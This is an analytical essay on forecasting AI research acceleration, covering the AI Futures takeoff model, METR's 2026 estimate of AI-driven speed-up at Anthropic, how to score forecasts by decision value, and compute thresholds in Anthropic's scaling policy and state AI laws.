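At first the main question is how soon an AI, called the Automated Coder, can do all of a company's coding. The modellers extend a trend, originally METR's time horizon, to estimate how much effective compute this AI will need. They then simulate how fast effective compute grows. Growth slows if chips, money and new staff become harder to find, and speeds up as AI helps with research.

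An Automated Coder can quickly write the code for an experiment, but the company still needs compute to run it. Progress then depends more on what the modellers call research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. An AI counts as a Superhuman AI Researcher once its taste matches that of the best human researchers. Reaching that level takes less time if AI already has good taste when it automates coding.

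After that, the company no longer needs human researchers. Better software gives the AI better research taste, so it gets more out of each experiment and improves the software again. In some simulations this loop leads to superintelligence within months, while in others it stalls until the company gets more compute. When the AI Futures Project published the model around the start of 2026, Lifland's settings gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year.

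### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

As software improves, AI gets better at research, but new ideas become harder to find. If research ability improves faster than ideas become scarce, each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the one before. Otherwise, progress slows unless the company adds compute.

A simplified version shows how sharp the dividing line is. Hold compute fixed and let AI do all the research. As in METR's eight-parameter model, $S$ is the efficiency of the software and $\beta$ sets how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Let $m$ be the percentage by which AI's research ability rises when $S$ rises by 1%. Then

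$$\frac{S'}{S} \propto S^{\,m-\beta}$$

and each doubling takes $2^{\beta-m}$ times as long as the one before. Suppose that $\beta$ is 1 and that the first doubling takes three months:

| $m$ | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 5 years |
| 1 | The same | 2½ years |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 17 months |

If $m$ is 1.2, the equation gives infinitely many doublings in 23 months. The AI Futures Model prevents this with an assumed upper limit on intelligence.

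To measure $m$, an evaluator would have to compare AI's research ability before and after a doubling of software efficiency. Research ability would rise by 74% if $m$ were 0.8 and by 130% if $m$ were 1.2. Distinguishing these two cases requires a reliable measure of research ability, and coding benchmark scores are a poor substitute.

A model's forecasts also depend on its equations. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues changed the model to reflect that a company must train a new system before it can benefit from better software, which lowered the probability it gave to very fast takeoffs. The forecasts had changed much more when this model replaced the one behind *AI 2027*. The median date for full automation of coding moved three to five years later, more because of the new equations than because of new evidence. The modellers had come to expect a smaller speedup in research from AI before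 it fully automated coding.

### Can research labour replace compute?

Automation would give a company far more research labour without giving it more chips. Research could speed up enormously if labour can replace compute, but if every idea needs a large experiment, most of the extra labour will be idle for lack of chips. Economists measure how easily labour can replace compute by the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute.

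Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimated $\sigma$ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their baseline estimate, which counts all research compute equally, is about 2.6, which would make labour a good replacement for compute. Their other estimate assumes that researchers learn from experiments close to the size of the largest models. Those models kept growing, so each experiment needed more compute, which offset the falling price of a single operation. This estimate is close to zero, which would make extra labour almost useless without extra compute.

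The following equation, a standard one in economics, shows how much depends on this number:

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho} \qquad\qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

$R$ is the amount of research, and $C$ and $L$ are compute and labour, all as multiples of their present levels. The equation gives compute and labour equal weight today. If AI multiplies labour by 100 and compute stays the same, the result is:

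| $\sigma$ | Increase in research |
|---|---|
| 2.6 (the baseline version) | 36-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0.1 (close to the version with large experiments) | 1.08-fold |

More years of the same data may not show which version is right, because the two versions differ in what counts as an input to research. Researchers could test this difference directly by checking how often methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, the baseline version is closer to the truth.

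Forecasters have had to choose something in between by judgment. Redwood Research's best guess, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, is that making everyone work four times as fast would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, which corresponds to raising the speed-up in labour to a power of about 0.4. Forecasters also have to convert increases in code output into a speed-up in labour. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) calculated that if people used to spend half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code, their research speeds up by a factor of $8^{0.5}$, or 2.8. With Redwood's exponent, AI progress would then be only about 1.5 times as fast. METR warned that AI-written code may be wordier or less useful than the code it replaces, in which case even 1.5 would be too high.

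### The prediction for November 2026

The AI Futures Model gives a probability distribution for how much AI is speeding up progress at a given time. With Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026, the most aggressive of the three forecasters', the model gave less than a 4% chance that the speedup would be 1.7x or more in November. On November 5, METR published an estimate that the modellers interpreted as a 1.7x speedup.

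The estimate appeared in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. The modellers needed AI's share alone. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is $2^{0.8}$, or 1.74, which is close to their figure. The same calculation gives other answers if either number changes:

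| Total acceleration | If AI accounts for 50% | If AI accounts for 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 2.41 |

So METR's own range includes values that would hardly have surprised anyone. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for this year, and the top row is almost entirely within the range he expected.

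This was still a better test than most models of AI progress have had. The forecast had a date and a probability, and the modellers reported its failure within a week. But nobody had agreed in advance who would measure the outcome or how, and the modellers themselves converted METR's two numbers into the single number they scored.

If AI speeds up only software, a speed-up of 1.7 in overall progress also requires a larger speed-up in software. For example, if software and additional chips each contribute half of the growth in effective compute, software must improve 2.4 times as fast for the total to grow 1.7 times as fast. This difference explains an apparent contradiction. In Filan's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalls that the scenario had AI speeding up software progress by a factor of 1.5 in early 2026, yet Lifland and colleagues now consider reality five months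 ahead of the scenario. With software contributing half, a factor of 1.5 would speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.25.

### METR's evidence

METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29 and interviewed about 15 staff. Its main public evidence is a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reported 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October.

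Attributing the acceleration to AI was harder. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes the argument that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. The acceleration also began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. But METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

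In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these estimates very little weight. With Redwood's exponent, a 12-fold speed-up in labour would make progress about 2.7 times as fast, which is well above METR's central estimate.

#### Objections to the doubling

Rodriguez considers the philosopher Toby Ord's objection the strongest. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs tend to bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for this jump, Ord estimates that progress accelerated by a factor of 1.4. If AI accounts for 80% of that acceleration, it contributes a factor of 1.3, and the takeoff model's failure looks much less serious.

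Anthropic's estimates from April 2026 show how much one jump can affect the result. If the faster trend begins with Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the index grew 1.86 times as fast as before. If it begins with Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, the index grew 4.28 times as fast, because the estimate then covers a very short period dominated by Mythos Preview. METR had more models by October, and almost every variation of its analysis still gave a figure of about two. But varying the benchmarks or the statistical method doesn't fully answer Ord, because the issue is whether to count a jump from a larger training run as part of the trend.

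The size of the acceleration also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier ones, which METR says could mean that Anthropic was catching up. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced. All these scores come from tasks that are easy to grade, so they provide little evidence about whether progress on less structured work has sped up as much.

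#### The evidence nobody else can see

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that METR had based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the scores were only the part Anthropic had allowed it to publish. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

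Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. That may be right, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the number that turns a doubling into 1.7. METR's access makes its judgment valuable, but not conclusive. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's researchers disagreed, and METR says much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

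A modeller could ask METR for a narrower statement that reveals no research secrets, such as its probability that AI's contribution is above 1.5. That would allow a fairer score than treating a guess of "perhaps" 80% as exact.

### Keeping the simulations that fit

After METR published its estimate, Lifland and colleagues kept the model's equations and parameter ranges but discarded every simulated path that did not match an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026. In the remaining paths, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%.

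Filtering is a simple form of Bayesian updating, and it is a sensible way to use new evidence if the equations are right and the evidence is precise. METR's estimate is not precise. Suppose that 100 simulated paths have the following speed-ups, and that an estimate of 1.7 would be ten times as likely if the true figure were 1.7 as it would be if the true figure were 1.2:

| True speed-up in the path | Number of paths | Relative chance of an estimate of 1.7 | Weight after the update |
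|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 80 | 0.1 | 46% |
| 1.4 | 16 | 0.33 | 31% |
| 1.7 | 4 | 1 | 23% |

A strict filter keeps only the four paths in the bottom row. An update that allows for measurement error leaves more than three-quarters of the weight on slower paths. Someone who thinks the original distribution was badly wrong has reason to put more weight on 1.7 than this update does, but also has reason to trust the model's other outputs less.

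The surviving paths can also match the estimate for the wrong reasons. In the median surviving path, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. If the real speed-up came instead from something the model leaves out, the filter would still favour paths with high research taste, because those are the ones that reach 1.7. The model would then forecast an early Superhuman AI Researcher based on that taste.

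Lifland and colleagues found one sign of such a problem. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later, because the paths that had passed the November filter were typically rising faster than the two estimates implied. The November filter had selected paths that fit the latest estimate but had the wrong recent history.

A simpler extrapolation of research taste gave July or September instead of February 2027. Overall, they forecast that the milestone would probably arrive at some point in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post on the blog thezvi, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

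### Why the failed model still needs a new test

Lifland and colleagues also considered whether different parameter values or changes to the equations could explain their model's failure. One of their leading explanations involves coding by AI close to the Automated Coder level. They called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. METR's estimate did contradict an assumption that had made the model more cautious than its predecessor: that AI would not speed up research much before it fully automated coding.

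The estimate may also help to settle how well labour can replace compute. In the equation above, if $\sigma$ is below 1 and compute stays the same, even unlimited labour can increase research by at most a factor of

$$2^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Research can speed up 1.7-fold only if $\sigma$ is at least 0.43. Such a speedup would therefore rule out a value close to zero, as long as labour and compute have equal weight, compute for experiments did not grow unusually fast, and AI did not make better use of each experiment. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in compute for experiments.

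But a modeller who raises $\sigma$ to match the 1.7 can't then cite the match as evidence for the model. The match in the filtered simulations isn't evidence either, because the modellers kept only the paths that show a speed-up of 1.7. Those paths would match METR's estimate even if the equations were useless. Using the estimate was still right, because it was the best available evidence. But the revised model's fit is in-sample, so the model still needs to predict something that its makers did not use.

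One possible test is the next estimate of the speed-up. If AI's contribution rose from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November, the gain above 1 grew 3.5-fold in six months, from 0.2 to 0.7. If the gain keeps growing at that rate, the speed-up would be almost 3.5 in May 2027, compared with 1.7 under a no-change baseline. That gap is large enough for even a rough measurement to favour one forecast over the other. The modellers would have to publish the filtered model's distribution beforehand, and METR or another evaluator would have to use the same index, the same earlier period and the same method of attributing the speed-up to AI.

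A second test could happen sooner. The surviving paths imply that AI already has the research taste of a median researcher, and an AI company could check this without measuring the speed of progress. It could describe a set of finished but unpublished experiments to its AI and to its researchers, ask each to choose the most promising ones, and compare their choices with the results. If the AI chose much worse than the median researcher, most of the surviving paths would be wrong about the present, whatever they predict for the future. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assisted researchers and did not yet contribute much on its own, which is some evidence against those paths.

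The February date is a weaker test than it appears. If no Superhuman AI Researcher has arrived by then, the filtered model's odds against a rival that assigned the event almost no probability will only halve. The November forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. If companies do slow down, nobody will be able to score the dates as forecast, so tests of the model's description of the present will matter more.

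### What the agreement in August was worth

In August, Lifland and colleagues found it somewhat encouraging that time horizons, coding uplift and revenue gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Less than three months later, METR's estimate differed from what the model had predicted.

The three methods were less independent than they seemed, because each set only one input to the same model, the effective compute that the Automated Coder would need. All three versions shared the model's assumptions about how fast effective compute would grow, how well labour could replace compute, how research taste would improve, and how much partial automation would speed up research. The November prediction depended mainly on these shared assumptions. Agreement between the methods was evidence about how far away the Automated Coder was, but it could not show whether the model was wrong about how fast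 AI was speeding up research along the way.

Such agreement can be misleading. Suppose the three methods' dates share an error with a standard deviation of 12 months, and each date also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 4 months. Any two dates will then typically differ by about 6 months, which looks like good agreement. But the average of all three will typically be wrong by about 12 months, which is hardly better than any one of them.

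The forecasters' own judgments also made more difference than the choice of method. Each forecaster weighted the three methods and adjusted the result. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. These dates span more than two years, although all three forecasters used the same model and had seen the same evidence. Comparing the methods with only one person's inputs hides this source of error.

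The methods drew on different data, which protects against some mistakes. But the uplift method, which the modellers preferred, relied partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff. METR (2026) had already concluded in May that an earlier survey of this kind provided little evidence about risk, citing its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

The November update contains another set of forecasts that agree fairly well, this time for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

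| Method | Forecast | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 | METR's estimate for Anthropic |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 | Recent pace of progress |
| Growth in software uplift per index point | July or December 2027 | Staff reports, or an assumption that meaningful automation began within the past year |
| Share of research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 | Anthropic's figures |
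| Growth in labour uplift | Mid-2028 | Staff reports |

These methods share fewer equations than the three from August, so their agreement is stronger evidence. But most of them depend on information from inside one company, and the same people chose and built them after METR's report had changed their minds. If Anthropic's index overstates its progress, or its staff overstate how much AI helps them, several of the dates will be too early for the same reason.

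A more independent check would start from another company's data. The figures Naam used from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that AI performs much worse on real work than benchmarks imply. They don't refute METR's estimate, which concerns a different company and well-specified tasks. But a takeoff model depends on AI speeding up real research, so its makers should check whether their forecast still holds when they replace Anthropic's numbers with OpenAI's.

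## Measuring whether a model improves decisions

An accurate forecast is useless to someone who would have made the same choice without it. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways in which a weather forecast can be good:

- **Consistency:** it matches what the forecaster believes.
- **Quality:** it matches what happens (predictive accuracy).
- **Value:** it helps people choose better (decision usefulness).

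Suppose a modeller expects the Automated Coder in 2028 but publishes 2030 to avoid seeming alarmist. That forecast lacks consistency even if 2030 turns out to be right. Scoring rules such as the Brier score measure quality. Value also depends on the user. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) quotes Murphy's remark that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value", and Murphy also warned that value need not rise with quality when quality is measured by a single score.

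### Comparing choices with and without the model

To measure a model's value, an evaluator has to describe the decision first:

1. Name the decision maker.
2. List the options this person or organization really has.
3. Fix the date of the choice. A forecast that arrives later has no value for it.
4. Give a payoff to each combination of option and outcome.
5. Work out what the decision maker would choose with the model and without it, and compare the average payoffs.

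The last step is easy to get wrong because a decision maker without the model still has other information. If a company would otherwise extend a trend line, it should credit the model only with the improvement over that trend line.

Decision theorists call the difference in average payoffs the expected value of information:

$$\mathbb{E}_m\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[U(a,s)\mid m\big]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[U(a,s)\big]$$

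Here $a$ is an option, $s$ is the outcome, $U$ is the payoff and $m$ is the model's forecast. In the first term, the decision maker picks the best option after seeing the forecast, while in the second they pick one option without it. If the same option is best whatever the model forecasts, the two terms are equal and the model adds no value to the decision.

The value of a model's forecasts can't be negative if decision makers know how reliable the forecasts are, since they can ignore them. But people who trust a bad model too much can be worse off than if they had never seen it.

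### The cost-loss rule

Many decisions about AI risk come down to whether to pay for protection. Let protection cost $C$, whether or not the harm would have happened. Without protection, the harm costs $L$ if it happens. If its probability is $p$, going unprotected costs $pL$ on average, so protection is worth buying when

$$pL > C \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Someone who can prevent a loss of 10 by spending 1 should act at any probability above 10%, even if the harm is unlikely. If the spending prevents only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 20%.

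The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts gives its users the same rule in *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*. It also measures a forecast's value on a scale where 0 means no better than knowing the local climate and 1 means perfect knowledge of the coming weather. A probability is more useful to users than a plain yes or no because each has a different ratio of cost to loss.

### A less accurate model that is worth more

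Suppose there are 100 cases in which protection costs 1 and the loss without it is 10. The true risk is 5% in 50 cases and 15% in the other 50, but the decision maker knows only that the average is 10%. This is the threshold above which protection is worth its cost, so protecting in every case and protecting in none both cost 100 on average.

Model A gives a risk of 9% in every case. Anyone who follows it never protects, and expects to lose

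$$50 \times 0.05 \times 10 + 50 \times 0.15 \times 10 = 100$$

Model B gives 1% for the safer half and 40% for the riskier half. Anyone who follows it protects the riskier half and expects to lose

$$50 \times 0.05 \times 10 + 50 \times 1 = 75$$

Model B has the worse Brier score, about 0.120 against 0.090, mainly because its 40% forecast is far above the true 15%. The exaggeration doesn't affect the decision, because 15% and 40% are both above the threshold. Model B is therefore worth 25, while Model A is worth nothing because its forecasts, though closer to the truth, never change the decision. With perfect foresight, the decision maker would protect only the ten or so cases where harm was coming, at a cost of 10. On ECMWF's scale, Model B's value is 25 out of a possible 90, or 0.28.

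The ranking can reverse when protection has a different price:

| Cost of protection | Threshold | Expected cost with Model A | Expected cost with Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% | 30 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 7% | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 | 75 |
| 2 | 20% | 100 | 125 |
| 5 | 50% | 100 | 100 |

Model B improves decisions only for thresholds between 5% and 15%. At a cost of 2, it makes them worse. A decision maker who knew only the average risk would protect no one and lose 100, while one who believed Model B would protect 50 cases that aren't worth protecting.

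Model A has the better Brier score because the score in effect averages over every threshold from 0 to 100% with equal weight. If the cost of protection could be anything from 0 to 10 with equal probability, Model B's users would on average pay about 15 more than Model A's. The Brier score is therefore a reasonable choice if the evaluator knows nothing about the users, but an evaluator who knows that they all face a threshold near 10% should use that threshold.

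Model B is also easier to correct. After enough cases, someone will notice that harm follows its 40% forecasts only 15% of the time, and can adjust the numbers. The corrected model would be at least as good as Model A for every user in the table. Nobody can correct Model A this way, because it gives the same number for safe and risky cases. An evaluator should therefore check separately whether a model ranks cases correctly by risk and whether its probabilities match how often harm occurs.

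### Hospital forecasts and scarce supplies

Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023) applied this kind of scoring to forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States. In *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, they calculated how well each forecast would have guided the distribution of a limited stock of medical supplies.

#### How the score works

A planner must divide $K$ units among several places before knowing how much each will need. To minimize the expected shortage, the planner should divide them so that every place has the same forecast probability of running short. If one place had a higher probability than another, moving a unit to it from the other would reduce the expected shortage.

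The allocation score is calculated once the needs are known. It counts the shortage that a planner with perfect foresight would have avoided, so a perfect score is 0. Suppose a planner has 10 units for two places and, based on the forecast, sends 2 to the first and 8 to the second. They turn out to need 1 and 10. The second place is short by 2, but total need was 11, so a shortage of 1 was unavoidable and the score is 1.

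In the paper's example, a second forecast that doubles the expected need in both places leads to the same split and the same score, because the planner only needs to know how the places compare. Similarly, an AI safety institute dividing a fixed number of testers among several dangers could use a model that exaggerated all the dangers by the same factor, but not one that put them in the wrong order.

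#### What changed in the rankings

The forecasts came from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected them from research teams every week. Gerding and colleagues used forecasts made between late November 2021 and the end of February 2022, around the Omicron wave. These predicted hospital admissions 14 days later in the 50 states and Washington, DC. They set the stock at 15,000 units, which was too little at the peak and more than enough before and after it. For comparison, they also calculated the weighted interval score, which is closely related to the continuous ranked probability score, and included a simple rule that divides supplies by population.

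On January 3, 2022, near the peak, the two scores ranked the forecasts very differently. Lower is better for both:

| Forecast | Avoidable shortage | Weighted interval score |
|---|---|---|
| CU-select | 669 | 133 |
| Sharing by population | 865 | none |
| The Hub's combined forecast | 873 | 159 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 995 | 91 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 | 102 |
| UVA-Ensemble | 2,469 | 213 |

JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best interval score of the ten models but the third-worst allocation score. In many states its forecasts were closer to the outcome than CU-select's, but an allocation based on JHUAPL-Bucky's forecasts would have sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select's forecasts were generally too low, which hurt its interval score, but they were more accurate about how the states compared with each other.

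Over 13 weeks the two rankings were much more alike. The same four models ranked highest on both scores and the same five ranked lowest, though in a slightly different order. The model with the best interval score ranked fourth on allocation. USC-SI_kJalpha, which had the best interval score for January 3, ranked last on both scores over the whole period.

No individual team's model beat the simple rule of sharing by population, which needs no forecast. Only the Hub's combined forecast did, with an average avoidable shortage of 389 units against 464 for the rule. The difference of 75 units is 0.5% of the stock. Ranking the models only against each other would not have shown how little most of them could add to the simple rule.

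Gerding and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the test. The allocation was hypothetical, it assumed that every admission needs one unit, and the score did not account for fairness between states. The teams also did not know they would be scored this way, and they had submitted only 23 points of each distribution, so the researchers had to fill in the rest. A forecasting hub could avoid both problems by announcing the rule in advance and asking each team for its allocation as well as its forecast.

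### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

AI companies have begun to tie safety measures to the pace of progress, so forecasts of that pace now bear on real decisions. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary plan for catastrophic risks, one threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. One way to reach it is to have models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, if automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate progress further.

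Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, effective compute normally grows 9-fold a year, so at double the rate it would grow 81-fold in a year. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it did not mean doubling researchers' productivity.

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based that decision on expectations for future models and the overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models, according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The two statements are compatible because the second was about where the research is heading rather than about a particular model.

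#### Why a forecast can be the right trigger

Benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. In its filing of November 2, Anthropic admitted that it had once failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it happened. Suppose the evidence arrives three months late and new safeguards take six months to build. A company that waits for the evidence will be unprotected for nine months, but it would be ready on time if it acted on a correct forecast made six months before the acceleration.

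The filing does not specify how likely a doubling has to be before Anthropic "expects" it. Under the cost-loss rule, the answer depends on the price of each precaution. Suppose that being unprepared for a doubling would cost 100, that each precaution would prevent one such loss, and that the precautions have these invented costs:

| Precaution | Cost | Start when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
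| Log all AI development work | 2 | 2% |
| Pay for a full outside review | 10 | 10% |
| Delay the next training run | 20 | 20% |

Suppose two forecasters both have a median forecast of progress 1.5 times as fast as before. The first is confident and gives a 6% chance that the rate will at least double, which justifies only the logs. The second is less sure and gives a 24% chance, which justifies all three precautions. An evaluator who scored only the medians would miss this difference. For this decision, the evaluator needs to test the upper tail by checking how often events happen when a forecaster gives them a 5% or 25% chance.

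Much of the argument about Anthropic has been over whether the rate had reached 2. In August the company reported an acceleration of less than twofold, and METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted version of the report. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July. In the policy's example, a rate of 1.97 would mean 76-fold growth a year, compared with 81-fold at 2. METR's later range for October, from 1.3 to 3, would mean between 17-fold and 729-fold growth.

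Available measurements can't establish whether the true value is above or below 2, but we can choose precautions without knowing. If a doubling is about as likely as not, every precaution that costs less than half the loss it would prevent is already worth taking. Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might trigger less demanding safeguards, which would fit the cost-loss rule better than a single threshold.

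#### What the forecast changed

The policy's plans for this threshold include ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development that AI checks for threats, and systematic tests of Claude's alignment. But many of these are public goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic has a firmer duty to obtain a full external review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold, and Anthropic had just concluded that Mythos 5.2 did not. The November 10 filing said only that the company was evaluating the implications.

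Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. But on October 26, two weeks before it declared the threshold met, Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month. The declaration therefore can't have caused the delay, though the same evidence may have led to both decisions.

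To credit the forecast with any value, an evaluator would need a list of what Anthropic did after November 10 that it would have done later, or not at all, without the forecast. Outsiders also can't check the forecast itself. According to Zinner, METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from describing forecasts for future models, and the filing doesn't give the expected size or date of the acceleration.

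### Compute thresholds in law

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act both use a training compute threshold of $10^{26}$ operations to define frontier models. SB 53 counts compute from later training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as from the original run. Two decisions depend on this threshold, and they need different kinds of accuracy.

#### Is this model above the line?

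Classifying a finished model is a matter of measurement, and errors matter only near the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. If an outside estimate might be wrong by a factor of four in either direction, a regulator can still confidently classify a model estimated at $10^{24}$ or $10^{28}$ operations. The classification is in doubt only for estimates between $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ and $4 \times 10^{26}$.

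Many leading models seem to be in that range. Vladimir Nesov's revised estimate for the Claude Opus 4 models, for example, moved them from three times the threshold to below it. The typical error across all models would be a poor guide for a regulator, who needs to know how often the estimates put models near $10^{26}$ on the wrong side of it. The regulator could avoid most such mistakes by requiring developers to report their own figures.

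#### Where should the line be?

Choosing the line is a forecasting problem, because legislators want it to separate dangerous models from harmless ones for years to come. Suppose a dangerous capability takes $10^{26}$ operations to train today. Better algorithms will reduce that amount, and the published estimates of how quickly they do so differ widely:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Compute needed after one year | After three years |
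|---|---|---|
| 3× | $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ | $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 10× | $10^{25}$ | $10^{23}$ |

After three years, a fixed compute threshold would be 27 times too high on the slower estimate of algorithmic progress and 1,000 times too high on the faster one. Legislators therefore most need a good forecast of algorithmic progress, which Bio Anchors and the Full Takeoff Model got badly wrong. A perfect forecast of chip sales would help them very little. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 already fell below SB 53's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, so the law's duty to publish a report on each new frontier model does not cover them.

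Forecasting is easier when the legal threshold is updated often. California's SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year. If legislators acted on the advice within a year, the forecast would have to hold for about two years rather than indefinitely.

The best line also depends on which mistake is worse. A line that is too low burdens harmless models, and a line that is too high misses dangerous ones. If each order of magnitude of error costs $c$ when the line is too low and $l$ when it is too high, the expected cost is smallest when the probability that the line is too high equals

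$$\frac{c}{c+l}$$

Suppose that setting a compute threshold too high, and so missing dangerous models, is nine times as bad as setting it too low. The threshold should then have only a 10% chance of being too high. If a forecaster's median for the compute a dangerous capability needs is $10^{26}$, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the threshold should be about $5 \times 10^{24}$, or about a twentieth of the median. With twice the standard deviation, the threshold should be about $3 \times 10^{23}$. Legislators who set the threshold at the median implicitly treat the two mistakes as equally bad.

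The same reasoning applies to chip orders. Gerding and colleagues show that a buyer who pays $C$ per unit and loses $L$ for each unit of unmet need should order enough to cover demand with probability $1 - C/L$. A company that pays 30,000 dollars per chip and loses 100,000 dollars for each missing chip should therefore order enough to be 70% sure of meeting demand. This company needs a point above the median of the forecast, while a legislator who fears missed dangers needs one far below it. One model could work for both only if its whole distribution were reliable.

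A different measure might make the legislators' forecast easier. Kaplan discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their AI well enough. Better algorithms lower the loss even at the same compute, so such a limit would account for gains that a compute threshold misses. But it would not account for gains from later reinforcement learning, and AI companies rarely publish their losses.

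### Disputed payoffs and untried alternatives

The calculation is only as reliable as its payoff estimates, and people disagree about those. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Tech Trenches sees little harm in the delay because that quarter's products shipped on schedule. People also disagree about the benefits of delay. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. In that case, a delay would prevent less of the loss, and the threshold for delaying would rise.

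An evaluator can help without settling such disputes, by calculating the best choice for a range of payoffs and reporting where it changes. If the probability of harm is 50%, two people who put the ratio of cost to loss at 5% and 40% should make the same decision, but if it is 20%, they should make different ones. Gerding and colleagues did something similar by varying the stock of supplies from 200 to 60,000 units, and found that the ranking of the models for January 3 was fairly stable.

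This method is hard to apply when a model's user has no list of options or payoffs, as may be true of an official who wants to keep the public informed about AI progress. The best available measure may then be a general score, such as the Brier score, along with a record of how people misread the forecasts.

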